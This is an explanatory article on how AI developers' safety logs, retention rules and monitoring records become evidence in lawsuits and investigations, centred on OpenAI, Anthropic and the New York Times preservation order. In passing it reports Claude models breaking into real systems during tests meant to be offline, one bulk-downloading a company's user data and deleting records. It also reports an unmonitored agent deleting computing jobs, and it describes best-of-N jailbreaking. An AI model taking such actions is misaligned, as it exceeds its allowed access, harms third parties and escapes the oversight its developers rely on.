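# Safety monitoring logs as a legal liability for AI developers

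## What safety logs are and how they become evidence

A safety log is any record an AI developer keeps to detect or investigate misuse of its models or misbehaviour by the models. These records include users' prompts and the model's outputs, the scores that automated systems assign to them, flags that send conversations for review, reviewers' notes, and decisions to warn or ban users. Developers keep them to protect the public and their own services, but in a lawsuit or official investigation, outsiders may want them as evidence of what a user asked, what the model answered and what the company's staff knew.

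Most of the litigation is in the United States. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly describe how they monitor users, how long they keep data and how they respond to legal demands.

### From a prompt to a police referral

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings asking about a former employer: first the building's opening hours, then which staff work late, then how long the police take to reach that part of town. The case is invented, but the steps below follow OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), with details from Anthropic where its practice is better documented.

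The earliest record is the conversation itself, which the user can read in the chat history. If the account belongs to a workplace, the employer may be able to read it too. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI changed its enterprise privacy terms in May 2026 so that workspace administrators can view, export and delete their users' conversations. The developer's own staff have narrower access. Anthropic bars its employees by default from reading consumer conversations, except where a user agrees to share data as part of feedback or where designated members of its Trust & Safety team need the text to enforce the usage policy. Other companies' software uses the models through an API, and for business data sent that way, the OpenAI terms quoted by ConductAtlas give access to specialised outside contractors and to employees who work on engineering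 support, abuse investigations or legal compliance.

Software called a classifier then scores the conversation for a kind of harm, such as violence or weapons development. OpenAI runs classifiers alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. These tools analyse behaviour as well as content, because a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern. They produce a new record, which the user did not write and normally never sees.

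If the result is worrying enough, the system flags the conversation or the account for further review. A person can also start the process. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company reviews reports from users and outside parties. A flag links a particular account to a suspected violation at a particular time, and it sends the conversation to a human reader.

OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They may find a violation, judge that the user might commit violence, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. Even a dismissal leaves a record, and if the user in the example later attacked the building, one of the first things a victim's lawyer would look for is a record that a reviewer had read the questions and closed the case.

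Reading a logged conversation can itself create a record. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to models the company considers capable enough to require 30-day retention by default. It explains that Anthropic records every instance of human access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress. The log protects customers against snooping, but it would also show precisely when an employee first opened a given conversation.

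The developer may then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and watch for new ones. An appeal adds the user's explanation and a second decision to the file. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. A reversed ban leaves two contradictory judgments about the same user in the company's files, and either could help a party in court.

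In a small number of cases, OpenAI sees signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators then assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time, so the decision requires judgment, and the file will contain the reasons for and against notifying the police. Once OpenAI makes a referral, the police can read whatever it sends them.

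Child sexual abuse material is handled more strictly because US law requires providers to report it when they find it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider otherwise does not store prompts and outputs after processing.

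### Four kinds of record

Discussions of "the logs" often run together records with different contents, readers and lifespans.

*Chat history* is the copy of a conversation that the product keeps so the user can return to it. Its counterpart in the API is application state, the data that some features store to complete a task.

*Abuse-monitoring copies* exist for the developer's benefit. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes them from application state. OpenAI generates them by default for all API features, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI also states in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* that it may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat does not appear in the user's history. An empty history is therefore poor evidence that no copy exists.

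*Derived data* means the scores, flags and other labels that software produces from a conversation. It takes up little space and reveals less than the full text, so it is easier to justify keeping for years. A developer may still have it after deleting the conversation itself.

*Staff deliberations* are what employees write about a case, such as review notes, messages between colleagues, or a memo on whether to call the police. Much of this material may sit in email and workplace chat, outside the monitoring system. The retention pages that OpenAI and Anthropic write for users of their chat products don't specify how long the companies keep it.

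A litigant would use the chat history or the monitoring copy to prove the content of the user's conversation with the model, and a score to prove that the company's software had detected something. Only the deliberations or an access log would come close to proving that someone at the company understood it.

Some safety logs do not involve customers. Developers run their own models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, and record what those agents do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

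At least one investigation has already relied on stored transcripts of such agents. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. It gave METR wide access to the transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR.

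In one of the four incidents, a model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Such a business has never agreed to Anthropic's terms and has no chat history to consult, so the developer's transcripts would be the main evidence of what happened. Anthropic itself notified the affected parties, and did the same after finding less serious conduct on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the developer briefed the White House and told each agency involved.

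### How long the records last

A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before routinely deleting it. The table compares retention periods at OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI entries come from its chat-retention and developer pages and its workplace guidance, *Data governance and compliance* (2025). The Anthropic entries come from *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses.

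| Service | Ordinary period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | For security or legal obligations; no period stated |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; Enterprise owners can set a period of 90 days or more | Where the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or third parties; no period stated |
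| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Same grounds as for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise; no period stated |
| Claude, consumer | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Flagged text, up to 2 years; scores, up to 7 years |
| Claude, business plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Flagged text, up to 2 years; scores, up to 7 years |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days after receipt or generation | Flagged text, up to 2 years; scores, up to 7 years |

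Retention periods of 30 days are common, but for chat products the 30 days usually start when a conversation is deleted. A conversation that nobody deletes can stay on the servers for years. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep a version with identifying details removed for up to five years.

Anthropic's longer retention periods apply when its automated systems flag a conversation. The policies do not require a human reviewer to agree, so records of false alarms may be kept as long as those of real violations. The company may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and its classifier score for up to seven. For up to five years, it may therefore have a score showing that the classifier judged the conversation to be in breach, but not the conversation needed to check that judgment. A plaintiff could present the score as a warning that the company ignored,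 and the company would no longer have its best means of answering.

OpenAI's wording gives it more discretion. It can keep API logs past 30 days when, among other grounds, this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or any third party from harm, and it sets no maximum period. An outsider cannot tell from the policy alone whether a flagged prompt from last year still exists.

### The legal routes to a log

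If the attack in the example of the user with the grievance had taken place, at least four parties might want the records, and each would have a different legal instrument for obtaining them.

An injured employee might sue OpenAI, arguing that the company should have acted on the information it had. The employee would then obtain records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and data. Because OpenAI is a party, the employee can request scores, review notes and internal messages as well as the chat, if they are relevant to the claims. Once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected, the company also has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, even if it would normally delete it. A court can spell out that duty in an order. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate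 all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted, VentureBeat reported. That obligation ended in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

Courts often issue protective orders that let the opposing side obtain evidence in discovery but limit who may see it and how they may use it. For example, a judge might allow only the lawyers and their experts to read sensitive chats.

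The former employer might prefer to sue the user. OpenAI would not be a party to that case, but it would have useful data, so the employer's lawyers would send it a civil subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Instructions that OpenAI (2026) published in April require the subpoena to come from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for the Northern District of California, or to go through a California court first. The subpoena should identify the account, for instance by email address, since a name or an IP address may not be enough. If the law allows, OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything. It may object if the lawyers have not first tried to get the data from the user through ordinary discovery.

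How easily police can obtain a user's data depends partly on whether it is content or non-content data. Content is the conversation between the user and the model. Non-content data is information about the account, such as a name, an email address or payment records. OpenAI discloses non-content data to American authorities in response to a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. A search warrant is the hardest of the three to obtain because a judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Anthropic also requires valid legal process, and both companies make an exception for emergencies that threaten life or physical safety. Officers who need time to get a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90.

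It is unclear whether a classifier score counts as content or non-content data. Anthropic gives prompts and responses as examples of content, and names and email addresses as examples of non-content data. It does not list scores or flags under either, although a label such as "planning violence" reveals much about what somebody wrote.

Police demand is growing from a small base. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content and 620 for non-content data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 224 in the previous six months, when it disclosed data in response to 62 of the content requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025 and supplied data for both. These requests normally start from a known account, whereas a "reverse" warrant would seek every account that had entered a given prompt. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford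 CIS, 2025) has asked how OpenAI would reconcile such a warrant with its rule that a request must unambiguously identify the accounts concerned.

Regulators are usually more interested in the company than in the user. An agency that enforces consumer protection or privacy law can order a business to hand over documents and answer questions. In the United States, it often does this through an administrative subpoena or a civil investigative demand. After the attack in the example, the agency might ask how many similar flags OpenAI's reviewers had dismissed that year, what instructions they worked under and whether the company had described its monitoring accurately to the public. The answers would come from derived data and staff deliberations across many accounts.

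A developer could reduce its exposure on all of these routes by recording less, but that would weaken its oversight. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anyone looking for the dangerous exchanges afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts, and could not have found them at all if Anthropic had deleted those too. A log can support an investigation only if it exists and somebody can read it, and a litigant, a police force or a regulator can demand any log that meets those conditions.

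## Why misuse detection needs stored conversations

A developer that stored nothing would have no logs to hand over, so the case for keeping logs has to rest on a benefit that only storage provides. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some serious misuse looks harmless in any single request and becomes recognisable only when software compares requests made at different times or from different accounts. That comparison requires someone to keep some data for a while.

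The argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open who should keep the data, whether they need the full text, and how long "a while" should be. A developer's legal exposure depends heavily on all three.

### Misuse that a single request does not reveal

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. System administrators ask each of these questions every day. Together the questions are more worrying, although a tester hired by the company to probe its defences might also ask them.

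Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A single request may well look bad, and a classifier may block it, but the attacker's persistence is visible only across many requests. Curiosity or clumsy phrasing could explain one refused prompt, but they are very unlikely explanations for three hundred rewordings of it.

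Misuse of stolen credentials is even harder to detect. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the developer, so anyone who steals one can send requests that appear to come from a bank or a hospital. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. "Abnormal" here must mean different from what the customer usually does, so the developer needs some record of the customer's usual behaviour.

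Much misuse can be detected without stored conversations. A classifier can block a blunt request for help with a weapon as it arrives, and Anthropic runs such classifiers even on traffic it does not retain. Storage adds protection mainly against attackers who are patient or careful, or who hide behind someone else's account. Anthropic does not say on its retention pages how large that group is. The closest thing to a figure comes from its August 2026 risk report. According to a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

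### How weak evidence adds up

A calculation with invented numbers shows why comparison can work. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious. Suppose also that a classifier looks for a mildly suspicious kind of request, and that each such request is 1.3 times likelier to come from a malicious account than from an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, each request then multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 1.3:

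odds after *n* requests = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1.3ⁿ

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

| Suspicious requests from one account | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 10 | 14 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 in 530 |
| 40 | 36,000 | about 27% |
| 60 | 6.9 million | about 99% |

Sixty requests together come close to proving misuse, even though each one alone is almost no evidence. A system that deletes each request before the next one arrives can only assess requests one at a time, as in the top row of the table. An attacker can weaken the evidence by spreading sixty requests over six accounts, which leaves each account at about 1 in 7,300. Developers therefore want to link accounts as well as sessions.

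Nearly three in four accounts with the record in the 27% row are innocent. A developer that investigates them all will therefore mostly read the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, and will create flags and review notes about them.

Multiplying by 1.3 each time also assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once an observer knows whether the account is malicious, one request gives no further clue to the next. Real traffic breaks this assumption. For example, a hired security tester might ask forty suspicious questions in an afternoon because that is the job. After the first few, the rest are about as likely from the tester as from a criminal, so they add very little evidence. If the forty requests were really four batches of ten near-copies, and only one request in each batch counted as new evidence, the multiplier would fall from 36,000 to about 2.9, and the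 probability from 27% to roughly 1 in 35,000.

The example also ignores innocent-looking requests, which should lower the estimate. For an account with forty suspicious requests, twenty innocent-looking ones, each equally strong as evidence, would bring the estimate back to 1 in 530. A real developer also has to estimate the starting rate and the multiplier, largely from the offenders it has already caught, who may not resemble the ones it missed.

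### Campaigns that investigators pieced together

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. Anthropic found several clusters of activity whose operators used different tools and worked in different ways. The clusters looked unrelated until investigators compared their methods and aims and concluded that they were all part of the same operation. Investigators probably could not have reached that conclusion from a single conversation.

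In the same case, the attackers stole a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software vendors, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A second investigation concerned a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and investigators identified more than 20 organisations among its targets. Some individual tasks, such as registering a web domain, would have looked routine, but the group also had Claude rework malware that security products had detected, which a classifier might have caught from a single request. Anthropic's account does not explain what first drew its attention. The case is therefore stronger evidence that stored conversations reveal the extent of an operation than that they were the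 only way to expose it.

In biology, the text surrounding a request can matter more than the request. The National (2026) reported on a case from the same threat report that involved research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The work was ambiguous, but the institution associated with the research grant, which Anthropic did not name, added to the company's suspicion. Anthropic was banning the accounts it could connect to this "cluster of activity". A vaccine laboratory might have asked much the same scientific questions, so a tool that scored only those questions would have had difficulty distinguishing the two.

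Anthropic chose these cases and describes them as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. They show that comparing sessions and accounts can expose a campaign, but not how often it does or how many innocent accounts the same methods wrongly connected.

Stored conversations help detect misuse only if someone reviews them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) about the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had the transcripts it needed all along, but it noticed the intrusions only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

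### Scores without text

A developer could try to get the benefit of comparison while storing much less. In the invented example, it would need only one number per account. The classifier would score each request, update the account's odds and delete the text. A court could still demand that record, but it would reveal far less about what the user wrote.

A classifier's score covers only what the classifier was built to detect, and it exists only if the classifier was running. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological filters and flag logging were both off, the company could check for misuse afterwards only because it had stored the transcripts. It ran a newer model over them as a makeshift classifier. According to ai.rud.is, the model flagged 62 conversations, excluding deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

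False alarms are also hard to clear from scores alone. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and dismissing mistaken flags, and they need a record to read. In one accident at the company, an employee's AI agent, running outside the monitoring system, started further agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that the company cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

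To tell whether forty requests are separate pieces of evidence or near-copies of only four, a developer has to compare them with one another. It might be able to compare numerical fingerprints instead of readable text, but a fingerprint detailed enough to capture a request's meaning would also disclose some of it. Developers also need examples to train better classifiers. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of violations, which it could not do if it had kept only their scores.

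Summaries of many users' conversations do not solve the problem either. Anthropic's Clio tool extracts broad patterns of use without showing staff the raw conversations. Anthropic says Clio applies minimum group sizes and never analyses the behaviour of a specific person or customer. It might show that a type of fraud was becoming more common, but by design it could not identify the account responsible.

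The case for keeping text is therefore strongest for recent conversations and those that a classifier has flagged. It is much weaker for old conversations that nobody has had reason to question, because keeping them mainly guards against a fault in the classifier.

### Who has to hold the data

The argument for storing conversations doesn't require the developer to hold them. Anthropic states that, under its own retention rule, data retained through Amazon Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud and data retained through Google's agent platform stays in Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that leave the text under the customer's control. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in November 2026, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). OpenAI was testing its counterpart, Private Safety Processing,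 in August.

Dividing the record among customers can make misuse harder to detect, however. A bank's log may show unusual activity on one of the bank's keys, but it won't show that the same attacker is also using a retailer's key unless somebody combines signals from both companies. The ShinyHunters investigation depended on that kind of comparison between seemingly unrelated groups. A customer-held log is also of little use when the customer is the attacker.

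### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic has applied this argument since 9 June 2026 by requiring 30 days' retention of every prompt and output for its covered models. The requirement applies on every platform that offers them, including Anthropic's own applications and API and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the category as models that are a substantial step up in capability and create elevated risk if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic added the 5.1 versions in August and the 5.2 versions in November. Each Fable model is the same underlying model as its Mythos counterpart, with extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Fable generally and limits Mythos to approved partners.

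The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected organisations with zero data retention, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements they had already signed. These customers could keep their old terms by staying on older models, or turn on retention only in the workspaces where they wanted the new models.

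Anthropic justifies the rule by citing misuse that emerges over many requests: best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. By default, none of its staff can read a retained conversation. A small set of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves and audit logs that show access to their data. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

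These terms have loosened since June. A Hacker News discussion, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, preserves the original wording. In June, staff could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing, and their tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading it. The exception to deletion covered data that was "part of a safety investigation". By July, Anthropic had replaced the closed list of reasons for access with an example, dropped the sentence about export and extended the exception to anything its automated systems had flagged. Software can flag a conversation without anyone opening an investigation, so the newer exception, as written, lets Anthropic keep more text past day 30. The *Covered Models* page describes the retention period as "at least 30 days" and still refers to a safety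 investigation.

In its August risk report, in a sentence quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Anthropic's admission that it expects to lose customers over the policy deserves some weight, because it suggests the company probably believes in the policy, but it is not evidence that the policy works. A few months later, after many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found retention difficult, Anthropic offered eligible ones temporary zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. That would be reckless if stored data were essential for every customer.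 The offer makes more sense if Anthropic thinks the danger from known companies doing internal work is tolerable for a few months, while real-time classifiers still run and it can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

The threat report provides little evidence on whether the rule has helped. Only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards for greatly reducing their usefulness in harmful cyber tasks. Nearly all of the published successes came from older models, to which the June rule does not apply, so they support storing conversations in general but do not show that ending zero retention on the newer models has caught anyone.

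### Whether 30 days is the right length

The published cases give a rough idea of how long attacks last, and most fit within a month. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for about three weeks. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, for roughly two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Individual break-ins are much quicker. Anthropic describes one attacker who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another who took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A week of data might be enough for attacks like these. Biological weapons work is slower. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons in the risk report that meaningful help would require repeated interaction over weeks.

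Other evidence suggests that a month is too short. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three intrusions by its models, but it did not find a fourth, from January, until August. The fault on the contractor platforms lasted eleven months. If the company had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the January record and most of the contractor record. Neither episode involved the customers affected by the June rule, but a classifier that monitors those customers could fail in the same way. The exception for flagged conversations would not help, because the broken classifier would not flag them.

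The 30-day retention period may be based more on custom than on the study of attacks. OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and the version of Anthropic's privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas gives the same period for clearing deleted chats from the company's systems. A familiar number is easier for customers to accept and for engineers to implement. Those are legitimate reasons for choosing it, but they are unrelated to how long an attacker takes.

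Anthropic could provide better evidence by comparing retention periods. It could rerun its detection tools on campaigns it has uncovered, using only 7, 30 or 90 days of data, and publish how many it would still have caught and how many innocent accounts it would have flagged. Its policy pages contain no such figures. In July Anthropic referred readers to a technical white paper on the threat model and privacy controls for retained data, but the current page omits that reference.

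A fixed retention period also lets a careful attacker avoid detection by spacing out requests. In the invented example, an account that sent one suspicious request a day would never have more than 30 of them in a 30-day log, and the probability would stop rising at about 2.6%. With 60 days of data, it would reach 99%. Anthropic could catch such accounts by storing everyone's text for longer, or by carrying each account's score forward after deleting the text. The second option would be much less intrusive, but the company would have a rising score without the conversations that produced it.

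## The duty to preserve: when a court stops deletion

The duty to preserve evidence overrides a developer's retention periods, even when its privacy policy promises deletion. A court order can make the duty much broader. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal court in New York required the company to keep conversations that users had asked it to delete, and the requirement lasted 136 days.

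### When the duty begins and what it covers

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future one. The newspapers and other publishers suing OpenAI cite a 2001 appeals court decision, *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, for this test in their joint filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A formal complaint is the clearest notice, but a threatening letter or a serious injury may be enough.

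Suppose the invented ChatGPT user who asked about a former employer's building deletes those chats on 1 March and attacks the building on 20 March. OpenAI's software will purge the chats by 31 March. If OpenAI connects the attack to the account on 21 March, it should probably expect a claim. Letting the purge run would then be spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. If the user had deleted the chats on 1 February, the purge would have finished by 3 March, before the attack. That would normally count as routine deletion, even though the victims would have lost the same text.

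A victim's lawyer might argue that the duty began earlier, perhaps on the day a reviewer read the questions. That would be hard to argue if OpenAI's reviewers close many similar cases that never lead to a lawsuit, but the flag gives the lawyer a specific date to argue from.

Both sides in the copyright litigation rely on a 2003 decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, to define what a company must keep. The News Plaintiffs cite its rule that a company must suspend routine destruction and impose a "litigation hold", an internal instruction to keep relevant material. OpenAI (2025), in a brief filed on 23 May, cites the decision's limit on that rule, which is that nobody has to keep every email or electronic document. The duty covers roughly the same material as discovery, meaning material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case.

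A legal hold is easy to define when it covers one attacker's account, but much harder when the claim concerns what a model tells its users in general, because any of billions of conversations might matter and nobody has read them.

The duty also applies to plaintiffs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running account of the case, accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's internal use of OpenAI's models.

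### What happens when evidence is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to sanction a party for losing electronic data only if the party should have preserved the data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it.

Whether a company has taken reasonable steps to preserve data depends partly on what those steps would cost. In *Griffith v. TikTok*, which OpenAI cites, a California federal court in 2024 declined to punish TikTok for keeping its two-week retention period during a lawsuit. Preserving the data would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy and security concerns, and TikTok had offered a sample. The court later found no basis for inferring that the deleted data differed materially from that sample. A company can therefore sometimes continue routine deletion during a lawsuit, but it has to be able to justify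 doing so.

If the rule's conditions are met, the consequences depend on prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case, and on intent.

| What happened to the data | What the court may do |
|---|---|
| The company deleted it before it had reason to expect a lawsuit | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| The company failed to take reasonable steps, and the loss harms the other side's case | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
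| The company failed to take reasonable steps and meant to deprive the other side of the data | Presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |
| The company deleted it in breach of a court order | Under Rule 37(b), treat disputed facts as established, exclude evidence or award costs |

Courts do not demand proof of what a deleted conversation contained, because it can no longer be quoted. A 2019 decision cited by the News Plaintiffs requires only that the surviving evidence plausibly suggest the lost data could have supported the other side's case. Intent, which Rule 37(e) requires for the harshest sanctions, is harder to show. Carelessness is not enough, although a 2025 appeals decision, *Hoffer v. Tellone*, requires only that intent be more likely than not.

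In its May 2025 brief, OpenAI argued that the publishers would have to prove both prejudice and intent to justify any sanctions, but the rule allows curative measures for prejudice alone.

Careless deletion is riskier for the company once a court has ordered it to preserve its logs. The News Plaintiffs cite decisions under Rule 37(b) in which ordinary negligence was enough for sanctions. On that reading, a judge could respond to a careless deletion by treating the opponent's version of the facts as proved, whereas without an order the same deletion would lead only to a curative measure.

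### The January hearing

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging in part that ChatGPT reproduced its articles for users. On 23 January 2024 the newspaper's lawyers asked OpenAI in writing to preserve its models' output. OpenAI answered in February that it would keep following its privacy policies, and that retaining all ChatGPT conversations indefinitely would be disproportionate and not feasible.

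OpenAI says that the Times did not object until December. The News Plaintiffs' later motion lists an email from the Times to OpenAI dated 5 March 2024, but does not describe its contents. Either way, OpenAI had disclosed its deletion practice early, which is useful evidence that it did not intend to hide anything. Disclosure does not make the deletion lawful, however.

The dispute reached Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles discovery in the litigation, on 22 January 2025. She asked OpenAI's lawyers to imagine a ChatGPT user who finds a way around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she said.

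OpenAI argued that the tens of billions of conversations it had kept were more than enough for a representative sample. A sample that large reduces random error, but it cannot correct the bias in the hypothetical, where users selectively delete evidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 out of a million conversations reproduce articles unlawfully, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The company would still have about 900,000 conversations, including 30 infringing ones, a rate of 0.0033% compared with the true rate of 0.006%. Among the 100,000 or so deleted conversations, the rate would be 0.03%, nine times the rate in the retained set. Collecting billions more retained conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. If users deleted infringing and ordinary conversations equally often, OpenAI would be right and the deletions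 would not distort the sample.

At the hearing, Wang refused to order wholesale preservation. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted, and what legally prevented it from doing so, "as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

### The order of 13 May 2025

The publishers went back to the court in May with a letter arguing that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. Wang (2025) then ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from that day on. OpenAI had to store these logs apart from its other data. The order covered even logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep such data without a court order.

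OpenAI objected that the order came a day after the letter, before it could respond. It also disputed Wang's description of the material as data "that OpenAI has been destroying", saying that its users had chosen to delete the data and it had only carried out their choice. That matters for intent, since a company following a user's instruction may not be thinking about the lawsuit. It matters less for the duty to preserve, because OpenAI's own systems erase the data and OpenAI can stop them.

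OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May (Wang, 2025). OpenAI had argued that the deleted logs were irrelevant because it kept so many others. She answered that this assumed the deleted and retained conversations were alike, which her hypothetical had questioned. OpenAI had also argued that the burden was out of proportion to the case. She left that question open and kept the order in place while the parties gathered more information.

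This approach favours preservation when the facts are unclear, because a court can release preserved data later but cannot recover a purged conversation. Users lost control of their deleted chats before anyone had established that those chats mattered. One ChatGPT customer, Spark Innovations, tried to intervene to protect its confidential business information, but the court denied its motion on procedural grounds.

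### OpenAI's objections

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) filed an objection with Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation. It argued that the publishers had produced no evidence that ordinary users obtained articles through ChatGPT, let alone that those users deleted the results. The publishers estimated that 0.006% of the data might be relevant, and OpenAI called even that estimate too high.

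OpenAI put the archive at more than 60 billion conversation records, so even that small percentage would amount to about 3.6 million relevant conversations. On that estimate, more than 99.99% of the conversations would still have had nothing to do with the dispute.

OpenAI also said that full compliance would require months of engineering work and complicate its efforts to obey privacy laws. Its strongest argument concerned the API logs, which expired after 30 days regardless of their contents. Business customers could not ask OpenAI to erase particular logs, so the theory that guilty users were covering their tracks could not justify keeping them. Wang had still declined to release the API data from the order.

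On 26 June, Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. A district judge reviewing this kind of order decides only whether it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein's ruling means that Wang was entitled to draw the inference. It does not establish whether users really behave that way.

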